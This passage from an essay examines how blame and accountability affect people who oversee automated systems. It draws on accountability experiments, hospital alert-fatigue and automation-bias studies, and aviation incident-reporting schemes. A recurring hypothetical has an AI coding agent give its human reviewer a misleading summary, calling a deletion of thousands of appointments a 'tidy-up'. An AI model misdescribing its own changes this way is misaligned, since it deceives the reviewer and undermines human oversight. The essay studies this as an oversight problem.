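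Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested the effects of accountability on 325 participants, who gave their opinions on four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to explain their opinions to another participant, and the researchers either described that person as liberal, described them as conservative, or gave no description. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and half did so afterwards.

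Coders then scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. People who saw only one side of an issue scored 1. They scored higher if they recognised competing considerations, and higher still if they worked out how those considerations were related.

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written after taking a position |
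|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to answer to a person with unknown views raised the score by 0.49 among people who had not yet taken a position, and lowered it by 0.25 among people who had. Taking a position narrowed people's thinking only when they also expected to defend it to somebody; the anonymous participants scored about the same whether or not they had taken one. The improvement was modest, since even 2.05 is near the bottom of the scale.

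Participants also adjusted their opinions to suit a known audience. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers were more liberal, they averaged 5.49 if they expected to meet a liberal, 4.37 if they expected to meet a conservative, and 4.80 if they were anonymous. To the researchers' surprise, only people who had written down their thoughts first made this adjustment. The theory was that people adjust almost automatically to avoid effort, but these participants seem to have done it by thinking, perhaps imagining how the other person saw the issue.

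Ten years later, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research. According to Wilkins's summary, they found that accountability generally helps most when people learn before deciding that they will have to justify their decision, and do not know the views of the audience they will answer to. Wilkins adds that people outside laboratories usually know their audience.

After Monday, Joan knows that her boss dislikes wrong approvals, so the theory predicts that she will lean towards refusing. She can shift her criterion in this way without reading the code more closely.

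Tuesday's change is a new decision, but Joan may already have a public position to defend. Suppose she argued at the meeting that a reviewer with thirty requests a day has to rely on the agent's summaries. If she starts opening every file on Tuesday, she will seem to concede that she should have opened Thursday's. Blame could therefore keep her relying on the agent.

An experiment that Tetlock and colleagues cite comes closer to this situation than their own does. Fox and Staw (1979) found that decision-makers whose policy was failing were most likely to commit more resources to it when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board of directors. But those decision-makers felt that the policy was theirs, and Joan did not choose the agent. If the head of engineering chose it, the experiment may be a better guide to what the head of engineering will do: keep the agent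 and find fault with the reviewer.

In the 1989 experiment, everyone who was accountable knew it before taking a position, and nobody told the participants afterwards that their position had turned out to be wrong. They were defending opinions on which reasonable people differ. Joan cannot claim that the change she approved was sound, because four thousand appointments are gone. Someone who has made an undeniable mistake might stop defending it and learn from it, or she might defend the way she made the decision even more stubbornly. The theory gives reasons to expect defensiveness, but the experiment did not test how people respond to accountability after such a mistake.

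### Judged by the result or by the method

Holding people accountable for how they make a decision, rather than for how it turns out, may make them less defensive. Patil and colleagues describe why process accountability has usually done better than outcome accountability in the laboratory. People who know that a defensible procedure will protect them feel less anxious, and anxiety makes thinking rigid. They also know what to work on, while an overseer who is told only that she must be right gets no guidance on how.

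Some of the exceptions involve tasks that resemble oversight. Patil and colleagues cite experiments in which outcome accountability worsened performance on simple tasks that called for analysis, but improved it on tasks where people had to form an overall impression from many features. Reviewing code involves both kinds of task. Joan has to trace what a particular line does and judge whether a "tidy-up" should touch the deletion job at all.

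Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave people a rule for making predictions. Those who were accountable for their accuracy were less likely to follow the rule and looked for something better. Patil and colleagues, who cite the experiment, see this as a sign that outcome accountability can encourage initiative. If someone oversees an AI that is more accurate than she is, the same initiative could lead her to make more mistakes.

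Laboratory results may also favor process accountability partly because it seemed more respectful to participants. Patil and colleagues point out that in most of these experiments, people under process accountability expected an interview about how they had reached their decisions, which suggests that somebody is interested in their reasoning. People under outcome accountability often met nobody and received a bonus for being right. The comparison therefore mixes what people answered for with how much respect the researchers seemed to show them. Changing a word or two can make a polite request sound like a demand, or friendly curiosity sound like an accusation.

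In the 1989 experiment, participants who expected to explain themselves were more nervous than the anonymous ones (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), but they also had more fun (3.93 against 3.15). That combination seems unlikely at Monday's meeting. The head of engineering could have asked Joan to help everyone understand how the change had looked to a reviewer, or could have told her to justify approving it. Both requests are about her process, but the second is much more likely to make her defend herself.

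Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) found a different effect on accuracy in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*. They ran a ten-month tournament with more than a thousand forecasters, whom they randomly assigned to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for the accuracy of their predictions became more accurate than those who answered for how they reasoned (process accountability), and the gap widened over time. But process accountability led people to share knowledge that helped others make better forecasts. Patil and Tetlock were among the researchers, so the result can't be attributed to hostility towards process accountability.

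Forecasters regularly find out whether they were right, so holding them accountable for outcomes gave them a reason to learn from their results. Joan gets far less feedback. If one change in 5,000 is faulty and she reviews thirty a day, she will see a faulty one about once every eight months. She will hardly ever find out that a change she refused was sound. Judging her by results over less than several years would mostly reward or punish her for luck.

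The company could give the reviewer feedback more like the forecasters' by planting faults in her queue and promptly telling her which ones she missed. She would then have enough results for outcome accountability to be meaningful. Without planted faults, process accountability seems the better choice for rare faults, if the company knows what a good review looks like.

### Experiments on liability and reliance from 2025 and 2026

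There appears to be no experiment from these two years in which researchers blamed people for an AI error and then measured how carefully they checked the AI's later output. In the closest new studies, researchers assigned responsibility beforehand, as in the cockpit experiments.

Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, registered an experiment in which people forecast demand for products with the help of an AI tool. Some are told that they are responsible for the tool's errors, and others that an outside analytics team is. The main outcome is the weight people put on the advice:

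weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (AI forecast − first forecast)

If someone first predicts sales of 100, sees the AI's forecast of 140 and settles on 130, the weight on the AI's advice is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it. A high weight is a mistake only if the advice is bad, so the researchers will also compare people's forecasts with actual demand. Even then, they can't tell from the weight whether a person examined the advice or just picked a number between the two forecasts.

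A follow-up experiment will separate the effects of who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. Most of the older experiments combined at least some of these factors. A student who expects an interview also expects someone to look at her performance, and either expectation may change her behavior. Dharanikota and Ilango plan to recruit about 400 people for each experiment, and the work is due to end in December 2027.

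Accountability could also make people judge machines more harshly than human advisers. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla start from research showing that people penalise algorithms more than humans for errors. They argue that more accountable people examine advice more critically, so a highly but not perfectly accurate record draws their attention to its errors. If so, telling an accountable overseer that her AI is right 95% of the time might do little to persuade her to use it, because she will think about the 5% it gets wrong.

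*Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes an experiment on what happens when responsibility seems to move away from the overseer. Managers reviewed documents containing errors, which some believed came from an AI tool and others from an AI team member called Alex-3. Among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their staff charts, those who reviewed Alex-3's work monitored it 16% less intensively than those who reviewed the tool's. They also relied more on additional reviews by other people and placed more of the accountability on the AI.

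One manager told the researchers that when the company's own agent, Kevin, gets something wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. The finding fits the idea that people check less when they feel less answerable, which gives some support to holding overseers accountable in some form. But the researchers changed the label and did not blame anyone, and the label may have affected more than how answerable people felt. A manager could reasonably assume that a "team member" is more capable than a tool, or that somebody else has already looked at its work.

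An experiment on blame would also have to separate the effect of blame from the effect of seeing the AI fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, people offered an average of $0.27 to use an AI tool that had made one error, $0.24 after three errors and $0.21 after five. Other research, cited by Kupfer and colleagues, found that people who had encountered a system's errors verified its output more afterwards, without anyone blaming them.

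Researchers could separate the effect of blame from the effect of learning what went wrong by giving every participant an AI output with a fault that most people miss, then explaining the fault to all of them. A supervisor would blame a randomly chosen half of those who had missed it and speak neutrally to the rest. Everyone would then review more outputs, some with planted faults. The researchers would record who opened the files, how many faults they stopped and how many sound outputs they refused, to tell whether people were checking better or just refusing more. They could also vary whether people had a fair chance of spotting the original fault, since people may react differently when they know they could have caught it.

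If blame raised the share of people who opened a file from 50% to 60%, such an experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, whereas Kupfer and colleagues had about 30.

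## How clinicians respond when alerts and AI advice are wrong

Until somebody runs an experiment like that, hospitals provide the best baseline. Their software gives clinicians irrelevant warnings all day, misses some real dangers and sometimes recommends the wrong thing, and usually nobody is blamed. If clinicians ignore, follow or distrust software under those conditions, then seeing Joan do the same next week is poor evidence that Monday's meeting changed her.

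### False alarms

When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's record system may warn about an allergy, a dose or a clash with another drug. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. But an override rate does not show how often doctors are wrong, because overriding is the correct response to an irrelevant warning.

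Judging whether doctors respond well to alerts requires reading the patients' records. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed records for 382 drug alerts from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. A panel of clinicians judged whether each alert suited the patient's condition and whether the doctor had responded well. Only 28 alerts were relevant. Doctors overrode 355 alerts, and the panel considered 340 of those overrides (about 96%) justified. The other 15 were overrides of relevant alerts, which means doctors overrode more than half of the relevant alerts.

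The doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and 92.7% of the alerts were irrelevant. The two rates nearly match, but only 13 of the 27 alerts the doctors did not override were relevant, so the match does not show that they sorted the alerts accurately. Ancker and colleagues mention "probability matching", a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as responding is useful, which could produce this pattern without any carelessness or fear. The doctors could still tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones fairly well. They heeded 46% of the relevant alerts and only about 4% of the irrelevant ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.7, but they needed strong evidence before they changed an order.

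These figures are rough because Park and colleagues deliberately chose types of alert that doctors often override, and the reviewers' agreement about the doctors' responses was only fair. The study also gives reason to doubt override rates taken straight from a computer log. In the log, 182 of the 382 alerts counted as not overridden because the doctor had dropped the order, but in at least 155 of those cases the doctor prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours.

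Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. Clinicians may get too many alerts to pick out the ones that matter (cognitive overload), or they may respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it (desensitisation). A hospital would address overload by showing fewer alerts, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

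The researchers used records from 2010 to mid-2013 for 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received nearly 1.6 million alerts. Most were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and the rest were drug warnings. If overload was the problem, acceptance should have been lower among clinicians who had more work, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more repeats of the same alert for the same patient. Desensitisation should have made acceptance of a new reminder peak early and then decline, which the researchers could check for the six new reminders they could follow for long enough.

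The results mostly supported the overload explanation. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. But the number of patients or visits per clinician did not affect acceptance. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of the six new reminders, which was about flu vaccination. Patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

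About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats. After clinicians overrode a drug warning once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year. In many of those cases, the clinician had probably already considered the issue and made a decision.

The study does not rule out desensitisation. Six reminders are few, and the typical clinician was already receiving more than 4,000 a year, so some may have been numb to reminders before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own study also compared different clinicians, who may have differed in other ways. However, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted reminders more often, which overload does not easily explain.

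Doctors' own accounts show signs of both desensitisation and overload. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some failed to notice alerts. Many recognised an alert by its title or colour and dismissed it without reading further, and others found it tiring to work out what alerts meant. They recalled being anxious about alerts at first and growing complacent, which sounds like desensitisation. But they minded the number of alerts mainly when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several came at once, which is closer to overload. They also learned to click through alerts by watching colleagues do it.

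After making an error, some of the doctors had stopped clicking through alerts automatically. One said the habit came back once nothing had gone wrong for a long time. If Joan checks more carefully for a few weeks after the deletions, the mistake alone might explain it, so the head of engineering should be slow to conclude that the meeting caused the change.

For a second set of interviews, reported in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) spoke to 15 clinicians who receive pop-up alerts and seven people who help run the alert system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The clinicians were willing to tolerate false alarms about serious dangers. But they had lost trust in the alerts because of false alarms, and described overriding most alerts whether or not the alerts were appropriate. One clinician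 could not remember ever catching a new case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because of the sepsis alert.

### Missed warnings

An alert system can give clinicians many false alarms and still miss most of the cases it is meant to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an independent test of a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted. Across 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of the model's alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

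People can do worse with software that fails to warn them of a danger than with no warnings at all. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 senior medical students nine patients' cases and a list of drugs to prescribe for each. Every list contained one drug that would be dangerous for that patient. The software gave no alerts in three cases and correctly warned about the dangerous drug in another three. In the remaining three, it warned about a safe drug but not the dangerous one.

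| What the software did | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Warned about the dangerous drug | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Warned about a safe drug instead | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them in a drug reference, which they could open from the same screen. Harder cases and interruptions made no significant difference, although many researchers had thought automation bias occurred only when people had several competing tasks. Some of the rise in missed dangers may have another cause, because every case with a missing warning also had a false one. A student who had just dealt with the false warning may have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking.

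These students obeyed nearly two-thirds of false warnings, while the doctors in Seoul ignored almost all of theirs. This is most likely because the two groups had learned to expect different things from alerts. The students had been told that initial testing showed the alerts to be highly accurate, and had seen only a handful. Hospital doctors have seen thousands, most of them useless. Similar errors can therefore lead people to obey a system or ignore it, depending on their experience with it.

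Experienced specialists also miss more cancers when AI fails to flag them. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 sets of mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. For the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

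For the 14 cases in which the AI had raised a false alarm, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) takes this as a sign that readers are reasonably sceptical of what AI flags. Having AI may also have made the readers less willing to call anyone back, which would have helped with false alarms and hurt with missed cancers. The readings without AI always came first, so a change between the two sessions could also have contributed.

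Doctors usually recognize an irrelevant warning at once. But when a system fails to warn of a problem, the screen looks the same as when nothing is wrong, so the doctor may learn of the problem much later or never. Clinicians therefore get plenty of practice at dismissing false alarms but hardly any at questioning whether the absence of a warning means that nothing is wrong.

This makes the effect of blame especially hard to study after a missed warning, because the incident is often how the overseer first learns that the system can miss things. Joan found out that the scanner had a blind spot, and a few days later her boss named her in front of everyone. If she no longer trusts the scanner's green mark, the blind spot alone could explain why.

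Simply working with AI may also make overseers worse at catching what it misses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that highlights growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before it was introduced to 22.4% after. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so something else may have caused the drop.

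### Wrong recommendations

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a smaller experiment on brain scans, in which nine readers judged the same 20 cases with and without AI. The table gives the share of mammograms that readers graded correctly, and the share of brain scans they called unremarkable when the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm.

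| Readers' experience | Mammograms, AI right | Mammograms, AI wrong | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures overstate the harm. Dratsch and colleagues had no group working without AI, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a real product's would be. The brain-scan experiment included an unaided comparison, but each percentage is based on only 30 readings. Experience helped in both experiments, and it seems to have fully protected the most senior readers of the brain scans.

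Larger studies confirm that wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that incorrect AI recommendations pushed the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals significantly below their unaided level. In another experiment, with 457 clinicians, a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss, according to *From model failure to system harm*.

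Training may not prevent this either. Qazi and colleagues gave six invented cases to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The physicians could consult ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's answers to three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned significantly less accurately than the others. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial does not show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

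A simple explanation is that clinicians often cannot tell good advice from bad, as *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) concludes from a review of the research. The problem may not be limited to advice from machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

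Nobody blamed these clinicians for an incident before they followed bad advice. Dratsch suggested in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias, but the experiment did not test this.

### Losing trust after an error

The errors described so far mostly misled people who trusted the machine, but people who notice its errors may then trust it too little. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found reports of "trust collapse", in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI make a mistake, even though it was still performing as well as expected. Only two of the studies support this, so it is unclear how common the reaction is.

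In a trial of an AI adviser in 16 Kenyan clinics, clinicians said they lost confidence in the tool when its responses did not fit the case, and they ignored many recommendations that would have helped, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026). This suggests that even a minority of bad answers can lead clinicians to ignore useful advice.

Losing trust can be a sensible correction if the overseer had trusted the system too much. Clinicians who report losing trust in an AI may also still rely on it as much as before. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 used questionnaires or similar self-reports, and only 17 looked at behaviour such as overriding the AI.

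The review provides little evidence on how much clinicians react to the shock of an error and how much to the fear of being held accountable for it. Accountability came up in 27 of the 140 studies, but researchers rarely tested its effects. In 13 studies, researchers took the position that the clinician remains responsible for the decision. Clinicians who share that view might lose trust in an AI faster than people who hold its maker responsible for mistakes, but that would need testing.

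### Why hospitals keep alerts that clinicians override

Blame more plausibly explains the choices of people higher in the organisation, who decide which alerts exist. In Boston, members of the committees that govern alerts told Khan and Schnipper that safety leaders worried much more about a missing alert than about an unnecessary one. One said the balance leaned towards "over alerting is better than under alerting." Another said colleagues feared that without a pop-up someone would miss something, and the hospital would have a safety event or a citation from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals.

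Alerts therefore accumulate. Every month the information systems team reviews alerts with very low acceptance rates, usually 1% or less, and takes some back to the committees that approved them. The committees are often reluctant to retire them. The hospital has thousands of alerts and retires at most two a month, so removing 1,000 would take more than 40 years.

Keeping a rarely useful alert can be reasonable. If one alert in 100 is relevant, showing it is worthwhile as long as missing the problem is at least 99 times as bad as a needless interruption, as it probably is for a potentially fatal drug interaction. But clinicians put up with the interruptions, while the committee would have to explain a missing alert. If the committee ignores the burden of interruptions, it will keep every alert that might ever matter.

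That calculation also leaves out the effect of one alert on the others. Suppose clinicians get three reminders per visit and accept 20% of them, which makes 60 accepted reminders per 100 visits. If a fourth reminder lowers acceptance by 30%, as in Ancker and colleagues' study, the rate falls to 14% and the total to 56. If a fifth has the same effect, the total falls to 49. This is only an illustration, because the researchers found an association and could not establish that extra reminders caused the drop. But the typical clinician in their study already got 3.2 reminders per visit, about the point where another would start to reduce the total.

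It is harder to say how much of the accumulation comes from fear of blame, because a committee that cared only about patients might also keep a doubtful alert. Khan and Schnipper's interviewees gave more mundane reasons too, such as a shortage of staff to review old alerts and an approval process that takes months. A pop-up is also cheaper than fixing the underlying problem. For example, an alert about incomplete medication lists cost the hospital less than hiring and training pharmacy technicians to help complete them.

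There is little evidence about lawsuits. In the published quotations, committee members worried about accreditation and harm to patients but did not mention litigation. Khan and Schnipper write that companies selling alert content want a complete set so nobody can fault them for omissions, but they interviewed none of these companies. All seven people on the governance side worked in one health system, so staff at other hospitals may have different worries. A stronger test would compare how many alerts hospitals remove before and after a change in who is liable for a missing alert.

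### How far fear of blame affects clinicians' clicks

Clinicians sometimes think about the law when they respond to an alert. One of the Australian doctors was grateful for alerts about discharge medicines because a mistake could be disastrous and "it is on you legally." Another said that having to give a reason for overriding an important alert forced doctors to skim it, because it put some accountability on the decision. Requiring a reason makes doctors mildly accountable before anything goes wrong, and it seems to have encouraged at least a little checking.

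But a doctor can fill in a reason without thinking about the alert. One participant said that nobody had explained how to respond, so "you just choose something that makes sense." A hospital that looked only at the recorded reasons could not tell that doctor from one who had weighed the risk. When an alert went to a whole team, everybody could assume that somebody else would deal with it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that legal uncertainty might lead clinicians to order extra tests when an AI's output is ambiguous, though it labels the idea untested. It also endorses advice that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. Such a record could help investigators understand a decision, but it could also become another document that clinicians write mainly to protect themselves.

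The New York clinicians overrode more than 99% of their drug warnings, which suggests that fear of blame did not strongly affect how they responded. They had reason to fear it, because overriding a warning leaves a record that a patient's lawyer could use, and the mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had missed something the software had flagged. Either the clinicians gave little thought to blame or it mattered less to them than the nuisance of the alerts. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug warning, though they still accepted only 0.9%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners had less training in pharmacology and followed guidelines more closely, which would explain the difference without any greater fear of consequences.

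If Joan begins to ignore the scanner's warnings, a run of false alarms would explain it. Fear of another public accusation should make her pay more attention to them, though blame could still contribute if she has stopped caring about the job. If she follows another plausible but wrong summary from the agent, she is doing what radiologists and trained physicians did when nobody had accused them of anything. Blame isn't needed to explain why she would distrust the agent after watching it delete four thousand appointments, either, but a reviewer who refuses everything has probably overreacted to one failure in thousands of changes.

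Blame is a better explanation if Joan obeys a warning she privately thinks is wrong, or writes a justification only because someone might read it later. The same goes for a manager who admits that a warning is useless but will not approve its removal. In each case the person acts against their own view of the risk, which the machine's errors alone do not explain. Some nurses became wary of overrides after the prosecution of RaDonda Vaught, an American nurse who had overridden a medicine cabinet's safeguard before a fatal drug error. Their wariness looks more like a response to blame.

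## What punishment does to incident reports

RaDonda Vaught reported her mistake promptly, as safety experts ask people to do. Her hospital dismissed her eight days later, a jury eventually convicted her, and nurses' organisations warned that others would now keep quiet. Joan's company runs the same risk on a smaller scale, because its managers depend on reviewers to tell them when the agent behaves oddly, and every reviewer saw what happened to Joan on Monday.

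### From noticing a problem to fixing it

Suppose the agent again describes a change to stored records as a tidy-up on Wednesday, and Joan notices just before approving it. The company could learn from this near miss, but only if she recognises that it is worth reporting, decides to report it and describes it fully. Then somebody has to work out why it happened, change something and tell her the result, or she may not report the next one.

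Fear of punishment could stop Joan from reporting, or lead her to leave out how close she came to approving the change. It could also affect whoever receives the report. A manager who let the queue grow to thirty requests a day may prefer an account in which the reviewer was careless.

People also keep quiet because they are embarrassed, are reluctant to expose colleagues or believe that nothing will change, according to Hudson's *Drawing the Line*, a paper on aviation reporting for the Dutch parliament. Hudson cites a 1990 study of a petrochemical company, in which reports of near misses pointed more to hardware and design, and less to how the company was organised, than actual accidents did. Staff had apparently reported the problems they thought somebody would fix. A collection of reports can therefore be misleading even if nobody is afraid.

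A simple inequality shows how these motives combine. Let T be the punishment Joan expects for reporting, and e the time and embarrassment it costs her. Let v be the value she puts on the improvement her report might bring, q the probability that somebody else will reveal the event, and S the punishment for having kept quiet about it. She does better by reporting if:

v + qS > T + e

Suppose v and e are both 5, T is 20 and S is 50. Joan should report only events that have more than a 40% chance of being discovered anyway. She will report four thousand missing appointments, but not a near miss that only she noticed. If the company stops punishing people who report, reporting becomes worthwhile however small the chance of discovery. But if it also ignores what they tell it, so that v falls to zero, she still won't report anything with less than a 10% chance of being discovered.

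According to Eurocontrol's *Just Culture Guidance Material for Interfacing with the Judicial System* (2008), some air traffic controllers admitted that they file a report only when somebody else, such as a pilot, might file one too.

### How NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed while approaching Washington, killing 92 people. According to Christensen's *Learning from Incidents* (2007), the crash led to the first American reporting system, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots have a reason not to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. They instead send their reports to NASA, which has no power over them. Controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers can do the same.

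Hudson distinguishes confidential reports, like those NASA collects, from anonymous ones. NASA's analysts know at first who sent a report and can call for details, which they couldn't do if it were anonymous. The paper form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. Before a report enters the public database, the analysts remove the names of people and companies. They also remove dates, times and other details that could identify the reporter, or make them less precise.

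FAA regulations bar the agency from using the report against the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the same event in another way, such as from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days. The pilot can use the returned strip to prove that they reported in time.

Pilots lose this waiver if they report late, broke the rule deliberately, or have another violation on record from the previous five years. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities without removing the name. The waiver also doesn't bind employers.

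Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, consider the system's independence from regulators and employers critical to its success. In the early 2000s the system received about 30,000 reports a year. Experts analyse the reports, send alerts to manufacturers and airlines, and describe recent incidents in newsletters. But there are few analysts, so often they can only pass a story on to people who might face the same situation. Checking whether anybody then fixed the problem is largely outside their job.

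Legal protection has not made everyone equally willing to report. Norman, in *Whether Report?*, gives the average number of reports that ASRS received each month in 2022: 4,732 from pilots, 384 from air traffic controllers, 207 from maintenance workers and 160 from dispatchers, who share control of a flight from the ground. Allowing for the size of each group, he estimates that controllers under-report by about 50%, maintenance workers by 96% and dispatchers by 32%. He appears to use the pilots' rate as his standard, which would assume that people in every group encounter reportable problems as often as pilots do. That seems doubtful, though only a very large difference in how often they encounter problems would explain the figure for maintenance workers.

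Norman also surveyed about 400 American aviation workers and interviewed some. Almost all the maintenance workers and controllers said that the response to a report rarely included useful help, such as retraining, and was often punitive or felt that way. Thirty or more technicians may work on an aircraft during heavy maintenance, but one person signs it off as fit to fly. Similarly, Joan's name is on the approval, although the agent wrote the code and somebody else decided how many changes she would review.

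Lack of feedback discouraged people in all four groups from reporting. One controller retrieved the recordings and reviewed events privately before reporting them, because he did not trust the review committee to tell him what it found.

### Confessing to end the inquiry

Dekker and Laursen followed an organisation for two years as it stopped punishing people who reported incidents. The organisation, which wished to remain anonymous, had 1,400 employees, including 400 front-line operators who worked directly on a process in which mistakes could be dangerous.

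At first, operators involved in an incident reported it to a line manager, who usually responded with a reprimand, a reminder or extra training. Similar incidents then happened to other operators, because their working conditions had not changed. About six months into the study, the organisation let operators report instead to a safety team of fellow operators, and only this team knew who had reported what.

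People filed more reports after the change, and the reports were more detailed and relevant. This fits the usual view that fear suppresses reporting, but Dekker and Laursen give no figures for the increase.

Their interviews about the old system showed, more surprisingly, that operators had readily confessed to errors, partly because they expected other people to report them if they didn't. A quick admission satisfied the manager, who could reprimand the operator and close the case. It also spared the operator harder questions and made the regulator less likely to hear about the incident. One operator admitted giving a false account that the line manager had encouraged. The manager had assumed a single cause, and the operator had gone along with it because it made the front-line staff look better.

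So punishment had suppressed some reports and distorted others. A manager who counted reports would have seen plenty of confessions and might have concluded that staff were being open. The confessions would also have supported the manager's reason for punishing operators, which was the belief that their carelessness was the problem.

Joan could easily do the same. If she says she should have opened the file, the head of engineering can record that the reviewer failed to follow procedure, and both of them can get back to work. The admission is true, but the company would not find out that the agent had called a deletion a tidy-up, that the tests had no case for a missing end time, or that she was on her thirty-first request.

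After the change, operators said they had become more willing to report mainly because they could "make a difference", and less because they were safe from punishment. They also liked being interviewed by a colleague who understood the work and let them comment on the findings before publication. In the inequality, the organisation had both raised v and lowered T.

Those reasons may not be fully reliable, because people may prefer to say they wanted to help than to say they had been afraid. The organisation also changed who received reports, what questions they asked and what happened to the answers at about the same time. The study covered one organisation and had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effects of these changes. The researchers also worked closely with the new safety team. Operators might not have tried to make a difference if they had still expected a reprimand.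 The evidence that punishment distorted reports is stronger, since operators had little reason to invent a story about misleading their managers.

### Denmark's reporting law

In 1997 a freedom-of-information law forced Denmark's aviation regulator to disclose the contents of incident reports. Christensen, a director at the regulator, says that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level. He does not mention any punishment, so the prospect of exposure alone may have discouraged people from reporting.

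According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001 to require pilots, controllers and other licence holders to report incidents. Those who don't report can be fined. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps this immunity by reporting it too. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offence.

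At Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, reports go into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators give management a name only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or evidence that a controller is no longer competent. Naviair may then retrain the controller or take away some duties. It does not intend this as punishment, though a controller who loses duties may still see it that way.

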